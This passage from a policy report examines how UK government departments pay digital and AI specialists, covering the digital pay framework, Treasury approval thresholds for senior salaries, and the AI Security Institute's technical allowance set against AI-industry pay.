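The Cabinet Office encourages departments to use their pay awards to reduce the "internal market for skills", meaning civil servants moving between departments for money. UKDayOne wanted to go further and make the framework compulsory. It also proposed paying the allowances from a central fund, because some departments had stayed out of the framework rather than take the money from essential services. Central funding would tempt departments to label ordinary jobs as digital ones, so UKDayOne suggested limiting the number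 of posts each department could include.

The government has not agreed to any of this. GDS said in an early 2025 job advert, reported by Civil Service World, that it wanted a single career and pay framework "applied across government". But in a letter of May 2026, Mian pointed out that GDS does not control how departments hire or pay people, and that departments must also keep within central limits on staff numbers. He said the Treasury and the Cabinet Office would need to offer more flexibility and, "where necessary, strengthen mandates", which falls short of promising to make the framework compulsory. A central fund would probably be more effective than compulsion alone, since making the allowances compulsory would not help departments afford them.

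### Slow, secretive and out of date

The assessments take a lot of work. If a department has 500 people on the framework and rates each of them on six skills, it must make 3,000 judgements every year, and the people best qualified to make them are senior specialists who have other work. Self-assessment reduces the burden, but candidates have a reason to overrate themselves when their pay depends on the result, so someone still has to read the evidence. The published figures do not show how much time the assessments take.

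Applicants also learn their salary very late. At the Home Office they must accept a provisional offer before the assessment begins, and a Grade 7 outside London could then be paid anything from £62,732 to £80,400. Many good candidates will not go through a long recruitment process on those terms. UKDayOne suggested setting a minimum skill level for each job so that adverts could show a realistic salary. GDS's advert comes close to this by giving both the bottom and the top of the skill-based range.

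Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, defended keeping the framework's full pay ranges secret in 2024. He told Parliament that they were for internal use and that publishing them would reveal sensitive information about the market. This is not very convincing, because departments print their own maximums in job adverts. Secrecy mainly makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the ranges have kept up with private pay.

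The Home Office's maximum pay for a technical architect at SEO level did not rise between early 2025 and 2026. The post that Manchester Digital listed in early 2025 had a base salary of £44,720 and an allowance of up to £12,680, for a maximum of £57,400. By 2026 the minimum base outside London had risen to £49,850, but the maximum total was unchanged, so the largest possible allowance had shrunk to £7,550. The higher base would give a recruit on the maximum a better pension than the year before, but no more pay. The official range for the grade starts at £46,800, which is now below that minimum base.

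The Home Office's maximum for Grade 6 is £95,600, only £600 above the ceiling that the government replaced in 2025. The department therefore seems not to have adopted the higher rates, although it belongs to the framework and competes with GDS for developers. Burghart said in 2024 that the government was updating the framework to reflect the market, but a central update does little for staff whose department does not apply it. UKDayOne later recommended adjusting the allowances every year in line with inflation or private-sector salaries.

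An allowance is also easier to take away than a salary. The Scottish Government, which has its own pay arrangements, has been paying a separate digital supplement. Its *Digital, data and technology (DDaT) staff pay reduction queries* (2026) includes a request for the number of staff who will lose the supplement in 2027, and the requester described the loss as a pay cut of up to £5,000 each. A developer considering a government job would be wise to treat the allowance as less secure than the base salary, and banks may well do the same when assessing mortgage applications.

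The government generally responds to criticism of digital pay by saying that pay alone cannot solve the problem. Mian's July letter lists apprenticeships, retraining for existing staff and a scheme for people returning to work after a long break. These may well produce more junior developers but will do little to attract experienced people from industry. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's in-house AI team, told MPs that such people need a salary "in a range where they do not feel stupid for taking the job", according to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). She added that young people with a dream will accept less.

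### Why AISI stays outside

The AI Security Institute's adverts say its technical roles fall outside the framework because they require deep expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. That description is reasonable, but GDS could presumably add AI safety researchers to the list of roles, as it did with cyber specialists. Pay is probably the bigger obstacle. AISI's Level 5 staff have the same £61,620 base salary as a senior developer at GDS in London, but their total pay starts at £105,000, £14,505 more than GDS's maximum for that role. AISI's top salary of £145,000 is £35,000 above the framework's overall maximum. Its most junior technical staff would have a different problem, because their base salary matches that of an HEO, a grade below those the framework was designed for.

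## Getting a high salary approved by the Treasury

A department that wants to pay specialists more than the digital framework allows usually needs permission from the centre of government. For a group of staff in the delegated grades, it submits a pay flexibility case and must find savings to cover the cost. For an individual who would earn more than £174,000, it normally needs the approval of the Chief Secretary to the Treasury under the senior pay controls. These controls do not cap salaries and have some useful exceptions, but the department must get approval before it advertises the job, so it cannot respond quickly when a good candidate asks for more.

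### Pay flexibility cases

The Cabinet Office considers a pay flexibility case only when the department has no options left within the annual limit. To show that low pay is causing its staffing problem, the department can use vacancy and turnover figures for the profession, comparisons with other employers, staff surveys and exit interviews. It must also explain why its recent pay awards have not solved the problem, and officials will ask whether something other than pay would work better.

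Finding the savings is probably the hardest part. Suppose a department wants to pay each of 40 AI researchers an extra £15,000 a year, at a total cost of £600,000 a year. Replacing five contractors with employees would cover this, at an average saving of about £121,000 each. A unit without contractors would struggle, because it is difficult to prove in advance that higher pay will reduce turnover enough to cover the cost.

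The department's HR and finance directors clear the case, then its accounting officer and its secretary of state. Officials in the Cabinet Office and the Treasury then assess it, and the Chief Secretary decides. Even under the faster route for small groups, the Treasury may refer anything novel or contentious to the Chief Secretary. If union negotiations change the deal significantly, the department must tell ministers.

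The deadline for 2026–27 was 31 October 2026, so a department that missed it will probably have to wait for next year's rules. A department that submits a case cannot make its annual pay award until it gets a decision, unless the Cabinet Office agrees to an interim award. A case for 40 researchers could therefore delay a pay rise for thousands of their colleagues.

The Cabinet Office does not list its reasons for refusing cases, but its requirements suggest the likely ones. A case will probably fail if the department cannot show that pay is causing its problems, or if the savings are vague. Spreading the money across the whole workforce is also a mistake, because officials want increases aimed at particular shortages. New skill-based schemes are ruled out this year, so a flat allowance for a shortage profession is a safer request.

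### What the senior pay controls cover

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires the Chief Secretary to approve each new appointment in central government with total remuneration above £174,000 or a bonus arrangement above £25,000. AISI's advertised maximum of £145,000 is well below the £174,000 threshold.

"Central government" includes every body that the Office for National Statistics classifies that way, so the controls cover many arm's-length bodies as well as departments. They also cover further education colleges, as the law firm Irwin Mitchell explains in *FE colleges*. In public corporations, which are publicly owned businesses, the controls apply to chief executives, anyone paid at least as much as the chief executive, and people whose appointment needs a minister's approval. Appointments by the devolved governments are exempt.

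Total remuneration means base salary, fees, allowances and any pension contribution above the normal level, so a department cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a salary into base pay and an allowance. Bonuses have their own threshold, and the normal pension contribution does not count. On a base salary of £174,000 that contribution would be about £50,400 a year, so an employee can cost a department more than £220,000 without the Chief Secretary's approval.

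The Treasury converts part-time pay to a full-time equivalent, using 260 working days a year. Anyone paid more than about £669 a day therefore needs approval, unless they work less than two days a week and earn under £40,000 in any 12 months. A professor who advised a department one day a week for £750 a day would earn £39,000 a year and would not need approval.

When a department borrows someone from a private company, only the part of the salary that the government repays to the company counts towards the threshold for Treasury approval. In the Treasury's example, borrowing an employee on £250,000 needs no approval if the employer gets £100,000 back. A department can therefore borrow a very expensive engineer without approval if the company will pay the rest. But the company may want something in return, which is awkward if the department oversees its industry.

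A body that needs several highly paid people can ask the Treasury for a delegation, which lets it make a set number of appointments above the threshold without seeking approval for each one. It normally has to report regularly and cannot pay any of these people more than its chief executive. The Treasury also expects it to aim for the lower quartile of private pay, the level that three-quarters of comparable jobs exceed, unless it can justify something higher. Lower-quartile pay is unlikely to attract the best AI researchers. ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, has much wider freedom over pay.

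For senior civil servants, the table shows who approves a salary at each level, according to the UK government's guide for 2026–27.

| Grade | Department | Cabinet Office pay team | Civil service chief operating officer | Chief Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director | Up to £117,800 | £117,800–£174,000 | – | Above £174,000 |
| Director | Up to £162,500 | £162,500–£174,000 | – | Above £174,000 |
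| Director general | Up to £174,000 | – | £174,000–£208,100 | Above £208,100 |

### How the threshold rose

The original threshold was £142,500, the prime minister's salary when David Cameron took office in 2010. His government also published the names of highly paid officials. Personnel Today's *Whitehall HR directors earn more than prime minister* reported that 172 civil servants earned more than £150,000, including the Home Office's head of HR, who was paid at least £190,000.

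The threshold rose to £150,000 in 2017 and stayed there until June 2025, when the Treasury raised it to £174,000 and increased the bonus threshold from £17,500 to £25,000. *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval* (Markson, 2025) quotes a Treasury spokesperson as saying that average pay had risen since 2017 and that the threshold increase was below inflation. The new threshold is still close to its original benchmark, the prime minister's salary, which was then about £172,000.

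At the same time, the Treasury tightened the limit on annual rises that departments could give highly paid staff without approval, from 9% to 6%.

In November 2025 the Treasury began letting departments offer a new appointee up to 5% more than the post's last permanent holder without asking again, if the Chief Secretary has already approved the pay for the post. The limit was previously 2%, according to Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval*. On a salary of £190,000, the change raises the maximum increase from £3,800 to £9,500. It does not help with newly created posts, which include many AI jobs.

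These rules still appear to be current, because the government's May 2026 guide for the senior civil service uses the same thresholds, but they may change soon. Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, called for changes to civil service pay in a speech on 10 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* reports that a broader review is due before summer 2027.

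### Hiring an AI engineer on £190,000

A department might want to hire an AI engineer to lead its testing of new models, on a base salary of £150,000 and an allowance of £40,000. If it places the job at director level, the case must go to the Chief Secretary, because the total of £190,000 is £16,000 above the threshold. If the job were at director general level, the civil service's chief operating officer could approve the pay instead. But directors general usually run groups of hundreds of people, so an engineer's job would be very unlikely to qualify.

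The department contacts the Cabinet Office's pay team and fills in the Treasury's form, describing the job and its budget and explaining why the work matters to the government and what rare skills it requires. The department must also compare the whole package with those for similar jobs elsewhere and show how far it actually competes with private employers for staff. The Treasury does not accept head-hunters as the main source of these comparisons, presumably because they have an interest in high salaries.

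The department has to justify the allowance separately, since the Treasury does not normally expect a senior package to include one. The department also has to consider basing the job outside London and explain how it will attract a diverse range of applicants.

The accounting officer and the minister must both support the case before it leaves the department. Cabinet Office officials then check it and pass it to the chief operating officer and the Treasury's permanent secretary, and finally to the Chief Secretary. The Treasury asks for at least three weeks after receiving the form. With the earlier steps, the process could easily take two months.

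If the Chief Secretary agrees, the department can advertise the job at £190,000. The Chief Secretary may also allow a higher figure, say £200,000, for an exceptional candidate, but the department must not mention this in the advert. If the best candidate then asks for £210,000, the department has to apply again before agreeing, and by then the candidate may have taken another job. It is therefore sensible for the first application to include some room to negotiate.

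The Chief Secretary can fine the department up to five times the package, or £950,000 in this case, for advertising the salary or promising it to a candidate without approval. The National Audit Office may also qualify the department's accounts, or formally record a problem with them, and MPs may then question the permanent secretary about it.

The department can legally advertise the job without stating a salary while it waits for Treasury approval, as long as it doesn't promise pay above the threshold. This saves time, but an engineer who already earns a lot is unlikely to apply without knowing the pay.

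The department could also avoid needing the Chief Secretary's approval by offering a salary of £174,000 and the chance of a £16,000 bonus, because neither figure exceeds its threshold. The Cabinet Office would still have to approve a salary above the director maximum. However, the engineer might not get the bonus, because it depends on performance and the department can spend only 3.3% of its senior pay bill on such awards.

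### Keeping someone who may leave

The Pivotal Role Allowance is extra pay for a senior civil servant whom the department badly needs to keep. In January 2026 the government gave departments the power to approve it themselves for deputy directors and directors. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on the Senior Civil Service Pay Award 2025/26* (2025) links this to the Budget's plans for "streamlining pay controls". The Cabinet Secretary now decides whether to approve the allowance for directors general.

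The department must show that the job is critical to its goals, that a vacancy would do disproportionate harm, and that few others in the civil service have the necessary skills. It also needs evidence that the person may leave, such as an approach from a head-hunter. According to the UK government, the department must pay the allowance in instalments as the person reaches agreed milestones, and review it every six months. The allowance does not count towards the pension.

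Individual allowances have no maximum, but a department's allowances together should not exceed 0.5% of its pay bill for senior civil servants. A department with 100 senior civil servants earning £100,000 on average could spend only £50,000 a year on allowances, enough for one large allowance or a few small ones. The Cabinet Office may agree to a higher limit where the senior workforce is small. An allowance that took someone's total pay above £174,000 would presumably still need the Chief Secretary's approval.

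Departments cannot use the allowance to attract recruits or to keep engineers in the delegated grades, which makes it much less useful to a technical unit. A department can pay a director extra to stay on as head of an AI team, but it has to find another way to keep the researchers who do most of the work.

### Jobs above and near the threshold

In June 2025 the prime minister's office offered engineers and data scientists up to £200,000 to help "rewire the state" with AI. According to Sifted's *UK government offers £200k salaries to top tech talent* (2025), the office made the offer in a letter to a technology society. It wanted people from industry and academia and did not require government experience. The jobs were contracts or secondments of 6 to 18 months that could be extended.

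The letter was dated 11 June, about two weeks before the threshold rose, so the top salary was £50,000 above the limit at the time. It is unclear whether the Chief Secretary had approved the offers individually or as a group.

Most of the other highly paid technology jobs were for senior managers. The table lists six from 2026 and the approval each would need under the rules.

| Post | Advertised | Salary | Approval needed |
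|---|---|---|---|
| Director general for emerging technology and AI, DSIT | February | Up to £174,000 | Department only |
| Director general for digital foundations, DSIT | March | £174,000 | Department only |
| Director general for digital products, DSIT | April | £200,000–£260,000 | Chief Secretary above £208,100 |
| Director general for digital transformation, DSIT | April | £200,000–£260,000 | Chief Secretary above £208,100 |
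| Director general for digital and infrastructure, Department for Education | May | £200,000 | Chief operating officer |
| AI innovation director, Cabinet Office | July | Up to £163,000 | Cabinet Office pay team above £162,500 |

The two best-paid jobs are DSIT's *Director General for Digital Products* (2026) and *Director General for Digital Transformation* (2026). Their top salary is £40,000 more than the maximum recommended for permanent secretaries in 2025, so either director general could earn more than the head of the department. The director general for digital products leads about 600 people and runs GOV.UK. This is closer to running a technology company than to an ordinary policy job, which helps explain the pay.

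DSIT's *Director General for Digital Foundations* (2026) lists a salary of exactly £174,000, the most a department can pay a director general without outside approval. *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the maximum for the AI post, whose holder oversees AISI, was the same. Two jobs are not much evidence, but DSIT probably chose the figure to avoid the approval process. If so, the threshold works as an unofficial cap on pay for some jobs, although the Treasury insists that it isn't a cap.

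A department can pay well above the threshold without involving a Treasury minister. For example, the job advertised in the Department for Education's *Director General (Digital and Infrastructure)* (2026) had a salary of £200,000. This was within the pay band, so the chief operating officer could approve it.

The Cabinet Office's maximum of £163,000 is £500 above the limit for directors, perhaps only because of rounding. One of the new director's tasks is to help introduce pay arrangements "at pace" for people with advanced AI skills, according to *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Dunton, 2026). The government therefore seems to accept that its existing arrangements are too slow or too rigid for these people.

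None of the six jobs is mainly technical. DSIT's permanent secretary told applicants for the AI post that he was not looking for "the most technical person in the room". Departments often offer much less for senior engineering jobs. The website that carried the DSIT advert also listed a "distinguished engineer" job at HMRC, the tax authority, paying £86,000 to £110,000. The Treasury's rules would let HMRC pay far more with the right approvals, but a high salary is easier to justify for a manager of 600 people than for someone who manages nobody.

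### Is central control worth the delay?

The main argument for central control is that one department's salaries affect all the others. A department with an urgent vacancy has a strong incentive to pay whatever the candidate wants, and little reason to worry that staff elsewhere will ask for the same. Recent approvals for similar jobs are part of the evidence in each new case, so one generous decision can push up pay across government. The Treasury can see all the cases and refuse the weak ones. Ministers also have to defend these salaries in public, so it is reasonable for a minister to see the largest before the jobs are advertised.

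The controls also affect few jobs, since few civil servants, and almost no engineers, earn close to £174,000. For a job like director general for digital products, which was open to applicants for almost four weeks, another three weeks at the start makes little difference.

The delay matters more for scarce specialists who already have offers from private companies. A company can raise its offer the same day, while a department that has reached its approved maximum must prepare another case and wait at least three weeks. The process also favours jobs that are easy to compare with others, and a new kind of AI research job may have no equivalent in the public sector.

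Demand for such salaries is likely to grow. Senior officials accept that the government will have to pay some future cyber specialists more than the prime minister, according to Vumetric's *UK must pay cyber pros more than its Prime Minister* (2025). The threshold is only about £2,000 above the prime minister's 2025 salary, so many of those appointments would need individual approval.

In response to such complaints, the government has raised the threshold, introduced the 5% rule for replacements, reduced the ministerial approvals needed for pay flexibility cases and allowed more freedom over the Pivotal Role Allowance. But it does not seem to publish how many requests the Chief Secretary receives or refuses, or how long decisions take, so it is hard to judge how much hiring the controls prevent.

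A delegation with a fixed number of posts and a limit on their total cost is probably best for a unit that expects to hire several people above the threshold. The Treasury would still control the spending, but the unit could agree a salary with a candidate immediately. The unit would need a convincing reason to pay more than the lower quartile, but this should not be hard to find for AI researchers.

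## Building a salary outside the framework: the AI Security Institute's technical allowance

AISI can offer a researcher £145,000 without joining the digital pay framework or asking the Chief Secretary to approve the individual salary. Its technical allowance adds between £25,150 and £70,395 to base pay, and applicants can see the whole scale before they apply. But AISI does not seem to have raised the scale since 2024, and it is unclear who approved the allowance.

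### The five levels

The AI Security Institute's technical jobs run from Level 3 to Level 7. The salaries in the table come from its August 2026 advert. The last column applies the employer's pension rate of 28.97% to the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
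| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

Everyone at the same level has the same base salary, so any difference in their pay comes from the allowance. The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of total pay.

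The split between base salary and allowance affects what a promotion is worth. Someone who moves from the top of Level 4 to the bottom of Level 5 earns £10,000 more. Their base salary rises by £14,265 and their allowance falls by £4,265. The higher base salary adds about £4,130 a year to the employer's pension contribution. Someone who moves from the top of Level 6 to Level 7 also earns £10,000 more, but the increase is all allowance, so the pension contribution stays the same.

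The word "allowance" seems to have confused some applicants, perhaps because it sounds like a budget for equipment or travel. The AI Security Institute explains on its careers page that the term is civil service jargon and that the money is part of normal pay, which staff can spend however they like.

### Which jobs qualify

AISI says it stays outside the digital framework because it needs deep expertise in frontier AI. That reason is sound for most of its research posts but less convincing for some of its engineers.

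The AI Security Institute's advert for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, with a July 2026 deadline, contains the usual sentence about AI expertise and the full pay table. The job is to build secure cloud systems for the institute's researchers. AISI wanted a strong software engineer who was interested in security, and treated a practical understanding of AI risks as a bonus. Such an engineer could apply for a senior developer's job at GDS, but would earn less there than at AISI's Level 5.

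AISI has interpreted "technical" broadly since at least August 2024. That month, under its earlier name of the AI Safety Institute, it advertised a salary of £85,000 to £115,000 for a *UX Engineer* to design and build the screens that researchers use to test AI models. Experience of machine learning was welcome but not essential.

This is defensible because AI companies also need security engineers and interface designers, and AISI has to compete with those companies for people who can work quickly alongside researchers. It would also be awkward to pay two engineers on the same small team from different schemes. Still, a department that copied the allowance would need a better justification for these posts than a sentence written with AI researchers in mind.

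Non-technical staff are on ordinary pay, even in senior posts. In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Head of Finance and Business Services AISI* at a salary of £69,675 to £82,860. The successful candidate could earn less than a researcher at the top of Level 3, the lowest technical level.

### How AISI chooses a level

AISI sets each salary according to the scope of the role and the candidate's relevant experience. Some adverts are for one level, but when an advert covers several, AISI decides the candidate's level during selection. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for people who try to defeat the safeguards on AI models, was open to junior, senior, staff and principal researchers. In technology companies, "staff" and "principal" are ranks above senior that people can hold without managing anyone. AISI does not explain how these four titles correspond to its five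 levels, but a researcher can probably reach the upper levels without becoming a manager.

Technical candidates submit a CV and a short statement, then have one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. For the red team, the interviews include a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with AISI's senior leaders. A recruiter, whom AISI calls a "talent partner", explains how the institute compares the candidate with its existing staff. AISI's *Research Scientist*, an older advert that covered all five levels, calls this comparison an "internal benchmarking process".

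AISI does not publish the criteria in its adverts, and the digital framework is much more transparent about them. But AISI's applicants know exactly what each level pays, which probably matters more to someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid job.

It is unclear how much candidates can negotiate within a level. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead*, an advert for the head of a research team at Level 6, gives a range of £125,000 to £135,000 but says new entrants should expect to join on the minimum. DSIT puts this sentence in its ordinary adverts too, so AISI may have copied it without meaning to apply it. If it does apply, most outside candidates cannot get the top £10,000 of the range, and AISI can reward their experience only by moving them up a level. Candidates with a competing offer would benefit from asking early whether it applies.

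A manager who has to defend such a decision later would be wise to record the reasons for the level at the time. Level 5 pays at least £10,000 a year more than Level 4, and without published criteria, that record is the only way an unsuccessful candidate or an underpaid colleague can find out why someone else got the higher level.

### A Level 7 offer in detail

The next table shows what a Level 7 researcher receives and what DSIT pays towards the pension. The first column of figures uses the base salary in the older advert and the second uses the 2026 one. The third shows what the cost would be if the whole salary counted towards the pension. All three use the 2026 pension rate and leave out the employer's national insurance.

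| | Older rates | 2026 rates | If the whole salary were pensionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | £68,770 | £74,605 | £145,000 |
| Technical allowance | £76,230 | £70,395 | – |
| Total salary | £145,000 | £145,000 | £145,000 |
| Employer pension contribution | £19,923 | £21,613 | £42,007 |
| Salary plus pension contribution | £164,923 | £166,613 | £187,007 |

Paying nearly half the salary as an allowance saves the government about £20,400 a year on each Level 7 researcher, but the researcher earns only about half as much pension for each year's work as they would on an ordinary salary of £145,000.

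AISI has treated the allowance this way from early on. The 2024 advert for the interface engineer lists an employer contribution of £11,473 on a salary of £85,000. The contribution is 27% of the base salary alone, which was the average rate at the time.

Senior managers receive larger pension contributions than researchers. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, published in June 2026, offered a salary of between £100,000 and £162,500 for the official who runs the institute jointly with its chief research officer. DSIT would contribute £28,970 to the pension of a director on £100,000, which is £7,357 more than it contributes for a Level 7 researcher on £145,000. A director on about £129,200 would receive the same combined salary and pension contribution as that researcher.

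Many researchers may not mind that AISI's pension contribution does not apply to their full salary. Someone who plans to spend two years in government and then return to industry will probably prefer cash now to a slightly larger pension in several decades. The 2024 advert offered only 12 to 24 months' employment, so AISI was recruiting such people. The arrangement is worse for someone who wants a civil service career. It may be worth explaining to candidates from universities, who often have generous pensions and could assume that the contribution covers the full salary.

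AISI does not say in its adverts whether the allowance is a contractual right or whether it reviews the amount each year. Candidates may want to ask whether AISI can withdraw the allowance, as the Home Office can with its digital allowance, because losing it would cut a Level 7 salary by almost half.

### Higher base pay, same total

AISI's base salaries have gone up considerably, but its total salaries have not.

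| Level | Older base | 2026 base | Increase | Change in total salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | 11.6% | None |
| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | 11.4% | None |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | 10.4% | None |
| 6 and 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | 8.5% | None |

At every level, AISI raised the base salary and cut the allowance by the same amount, which was £5,835 at Level 7. The older base salaries for Levels 4 and 5 were already in use in August 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist AISI* still listed the older Level 4 figure in about April 2026, but AISI had switched to the new scale by July.

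The most likely explanation is that base pay follows DSIT's ordinary pay scales, while AISI treats the total as fixed and uses the allowance to fill the gap. New recruits gain a little from this because more of their salary is pensionable. At Level 7, the employer's contribution is £1,690 higher than on the old base. But employees' own contributions also rise with pensionable pay, so take-home pay will have fallen slightly.

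The adverts show only what AISI offers new recruits. AISI may have treated existing staff differently, for example by letting them keep their old allowance when their base salary rose. If it reduced their allowances too, their annual pay award did not increase their total salaries.

Prices and other salaries have continued to rise. If AISI had raised its top salary of £145,000 in line with the main limit on civil service pay awards over the last two years, it would now be almost £155,000. If inflation were 3% a year, two years without an increase would reduce the value of £145,000 to about £136,700 in the money of two years earlier.

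While the scale is frozen, AISI can still give individuals a rise by moving them to a higher level. But it can't do this for people already at Level 7, the top level, who are presumably among the researchers it most wants to keep.

AISI was still using the August pay scale in its red team advert, which closed on 30 September 2026. Its recruitment site listed eight openings in October but no salaries. Base pay may have risen again since then. In November, DSIT offered SEOs in London a minimum of £48,540, which is £1,185 more than AISI's Level 4 base. If AISI has adopted that figure and kept total pay the same, the smallest Level 4 allowance is now £36,460.

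### Why the scale stops at £145,000

AISI's top salary was £145,000, just below the Treasury's old approval threshold of £150,000. The limits of its pay ranges go up in steps of £10,000 from £65,000, so this was the last step below the threshold. AISI may have chosen its maximum to avoid having to ask a Treasury minister to approve every senior researcher's pay.

This is only an inference, as AISI's adverts give no reason for the figure. The maximum was also lower at first. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, an article about the institute's launch in late 2023, reported salaries of £85,000 to £135,000. If AISI had simply wanted to pay as much as it could without individual approval, it would probably have started higher.

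It is also unclear how AISI responded after the Treasury raised the threshold in June 2025. AISI had another £24,000 to work with but did not change its standard pay scale. However, its August 2025 job advert, *Research Director* (2025), says that senior technical staff generally earn between £105,000 and £145,000 but that AISI would consider paying more for this role. A research director would lead one of three technical teams, or set up a new one, and would typically have at least five years' experience of modern machine learning.

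The £145,000 maximum is therefore better understood as the top of the normal scale than as an absolute limit. In its more recent adverts, AISI says only that "most offers" fall within the scale. In October 2026 it was still inviting expressions of interest in becoming a research director. Under the Treasury's rules, it could pay a research director £170,000 without asking the Chief Secretary for approval. If the base salary stayed at £74,605, the allowance would have to be £95,395, which is more than the base.

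AISI has offered allowances bigger than base pay before. At its launch, it advertised for someone to lead its analysis of AI safeguards on a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. The maximum total was £135,000, of which 41% was base pay. In 2026, base pay makes up 55% of a £135,000 salary, and the employer's pension contribution has risen from a little over £14,000 to £21,613. AISI seems to have moved gradually towards a more normal civil service salary, mostly by letting base pay rise.

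### Who approved it, and what it costs

AISI explains to applicants how the allowance works but not who authorised it. It is also unclear how much the institute spends on allowances or how many people receive them.

Under the ordinary rules, an allowance this large outside the digital framework would need a full pay flexibility case, approved by the Chief Secretary. But AISI began as a taskforce with the Prime Minister's personal support, and ministers may have agreed to a special arrangement at the start. If so, AISI's experience would be of limited use to a department that has to apply in the normal way.

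According to the 2026 advert for a director, AISI had about 200 staff, of whom more than 100 were technical. If 100 people receive the allowance, it would cost roughly between £2.5 million a year (if all were on the smallest allowance) and £7 million (if all were at Level 7). An average in the middle of Level 5 would make it £4.8 million. The true figure could be lower if some technical staff are on secondment and remain on their own employer's pay.

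Under a 3.5% limit on pay increases, £4.8 million of new allowances in one year would use up the entire annual increase of an organisation with a pay bill of about £138 million. DSIT is very unlikely to have found the money this way. Excluding the allowances from the pension saves roughly £1.4 million a year, which must have made the proposal easier for the Treasury to accept.

Someone who wants to know whether the allowance was justified could submit a freedom of information request for the business case, its approval date, spending in each financial year, and the number of recipients at each level. The business case would be the most useful to other departments because it should show what evidence AISI used to prove that ordinary pay was too low, and whether it had to promise savings in return.

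AISI is not satisfied with the present arrangement. In mid-2026 it advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, including the technical allowance. The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes this work as a top priority for the institute's director and its chief technical officer. The recruit would help to develop "non-standard reward approaches", gather evidence on what other employers pay, and prepare the cases for individual senior salaries. AISI listed "improved clarity and momentum" on the allowance among its measures of success, which suggests that both were lacking.

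The job also involves dealing with officials in DSIT and other parts of government, which suggests that AISI cannot change the allowance on its own. The postholder, an SEO, would have to make the case for paying researchers more. The salary for the job was £44,620, less than a third of what a Level 7 researcher earns.

### What AI companies pay

AISI competes for staff mainly with the companies whose models it tests. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three companies can pay far more than the government.

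Their adverts have not always shown how much more. When AISI launched, OpenAI and DeepMind advertised "competitive" pay without giving a figure. London salaries in 2026 for similar jobs would be the best comparison, because American salaries are generally higher, but American figures give an idea of the scale. Fudzilla, a technology news site, cites data from the salary-tracking site Levels showing that software engineers at OpenAI start on about $238,000 and can earn up to $1.34 million. These amounts probably include company shares, whose value can rise or fall.

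At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, the lower figure is about £179,000 and the upper one about £1 million. AISI's most senior researchers earn £34,000 less than a new engineer at OpenAI in the United States, and about a seventh as much as OpenAI's best-paid engineers. A recruit at the bottom of AISI's scale earns £65,000, little more than a third of OpenAI's starting pay. Adding AISI's pension contribution narrows the gap only slightly. Even if the same jobs paid half as much in London, a senior researcher could still expect to earn several times more at OpenAI than at AISI.

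The allowance makes almost no difference for the most sought-after people. Fudzilla reports that the best AI engineers receive packages worth more than $10 million, and no plausible civil service allowance would compete with that. Raising AISI's maximum from £145,000 to £174,000 would still leave it far behind.

The allowance is much more useful for recruiting people from elsewhere. University researchers, engineers in ordinary technology companies and staff of charities that work on AI safety may well get a pay rise by joining AISI. The allowance also gives AISI a large advantage over the rest of government. The average salary at i.AI, the in-house AI team that Laura Gilbert used to run, was £67,300 in 2024–25. This would be near the bottom of AISI's lowest technical level.

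Gilbert's standard of paying people enough that they "do not feel stupid" is probably the right one for judging the allowance. A researcher who wants to work on AI safety in government may accept £145,000 from AISI instead of £400,000, but would find it much harder to accept the £75,000 that is all an ordinary department can offer, especially with a family in London.

### What AISI offers besides pay

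AISI's adverts put the salary near the end, after many other attractions. The most unusual is access to several companies' AI models before their release. A researcher at Anthropic can study Anthropic's unreleased models but would not normally see OpenAI's, and most academics have to wait for the public release. AISI's staff can compare models from different companies and tell the developers about problems while there is still time to fix them.

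AISI also promises "ample compute", the computing power researchers need for large experiments. Access to it is one of the main reasons academics move to industry, so it may matter more to them than a higher salary. Ellie O'Shea, a recruitment consultant speaking to The Stack at the time of the launch, thought some technical people avoid government jobs because they might not get to use the latest technology. AISI can answer that objection better than almost any other public body.

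Researchers can also pursue long-term ideas without having to turn them into a product, and AISI gives them opportunities to publish and to work with outside researchers. Its misuse team has published new methods of attacking AI safeguards and research on how attackers can corrupt a model's training data. AISI does not promise that staff can publish everything, and some findings on cyber-attacks or biological weapons are presumably too dangerous to release. But published work helps researchers get their next job, whereas work that a company keeps secret may not.

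Some people will care more about influence, and AISI's technical staff work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser and share their results with officials who make decisions about AI. Operational support leaves them free to focus on research, and they also get five days a year for learning and money for training and conferences. They have at least 25 days of holiday plus public holidays, with extra breaks for the whole team. Staff can sometimes work from abroad, and AISI can sponsor visas for technical recruits of almost any nationality, which DSIT often cannot do for its other vacancies.

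Several of these benefits depend on companies and ministers continuing to cooperate. If a leading AI company stopped giving AISI early access to its models, specialists would lose one of the best reasons to accept a lower salary there, and a larger allowance would be a poor substitute.

Working at AISI may also pay off later. O'Shea pointed out that security clearance makes people more valuable to private employers and can lead to a higher salary in their next job. That helps AISI recruit, but also makes it easier for companies to hire away its researchers.

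## Appointing specialists quickly without open competition

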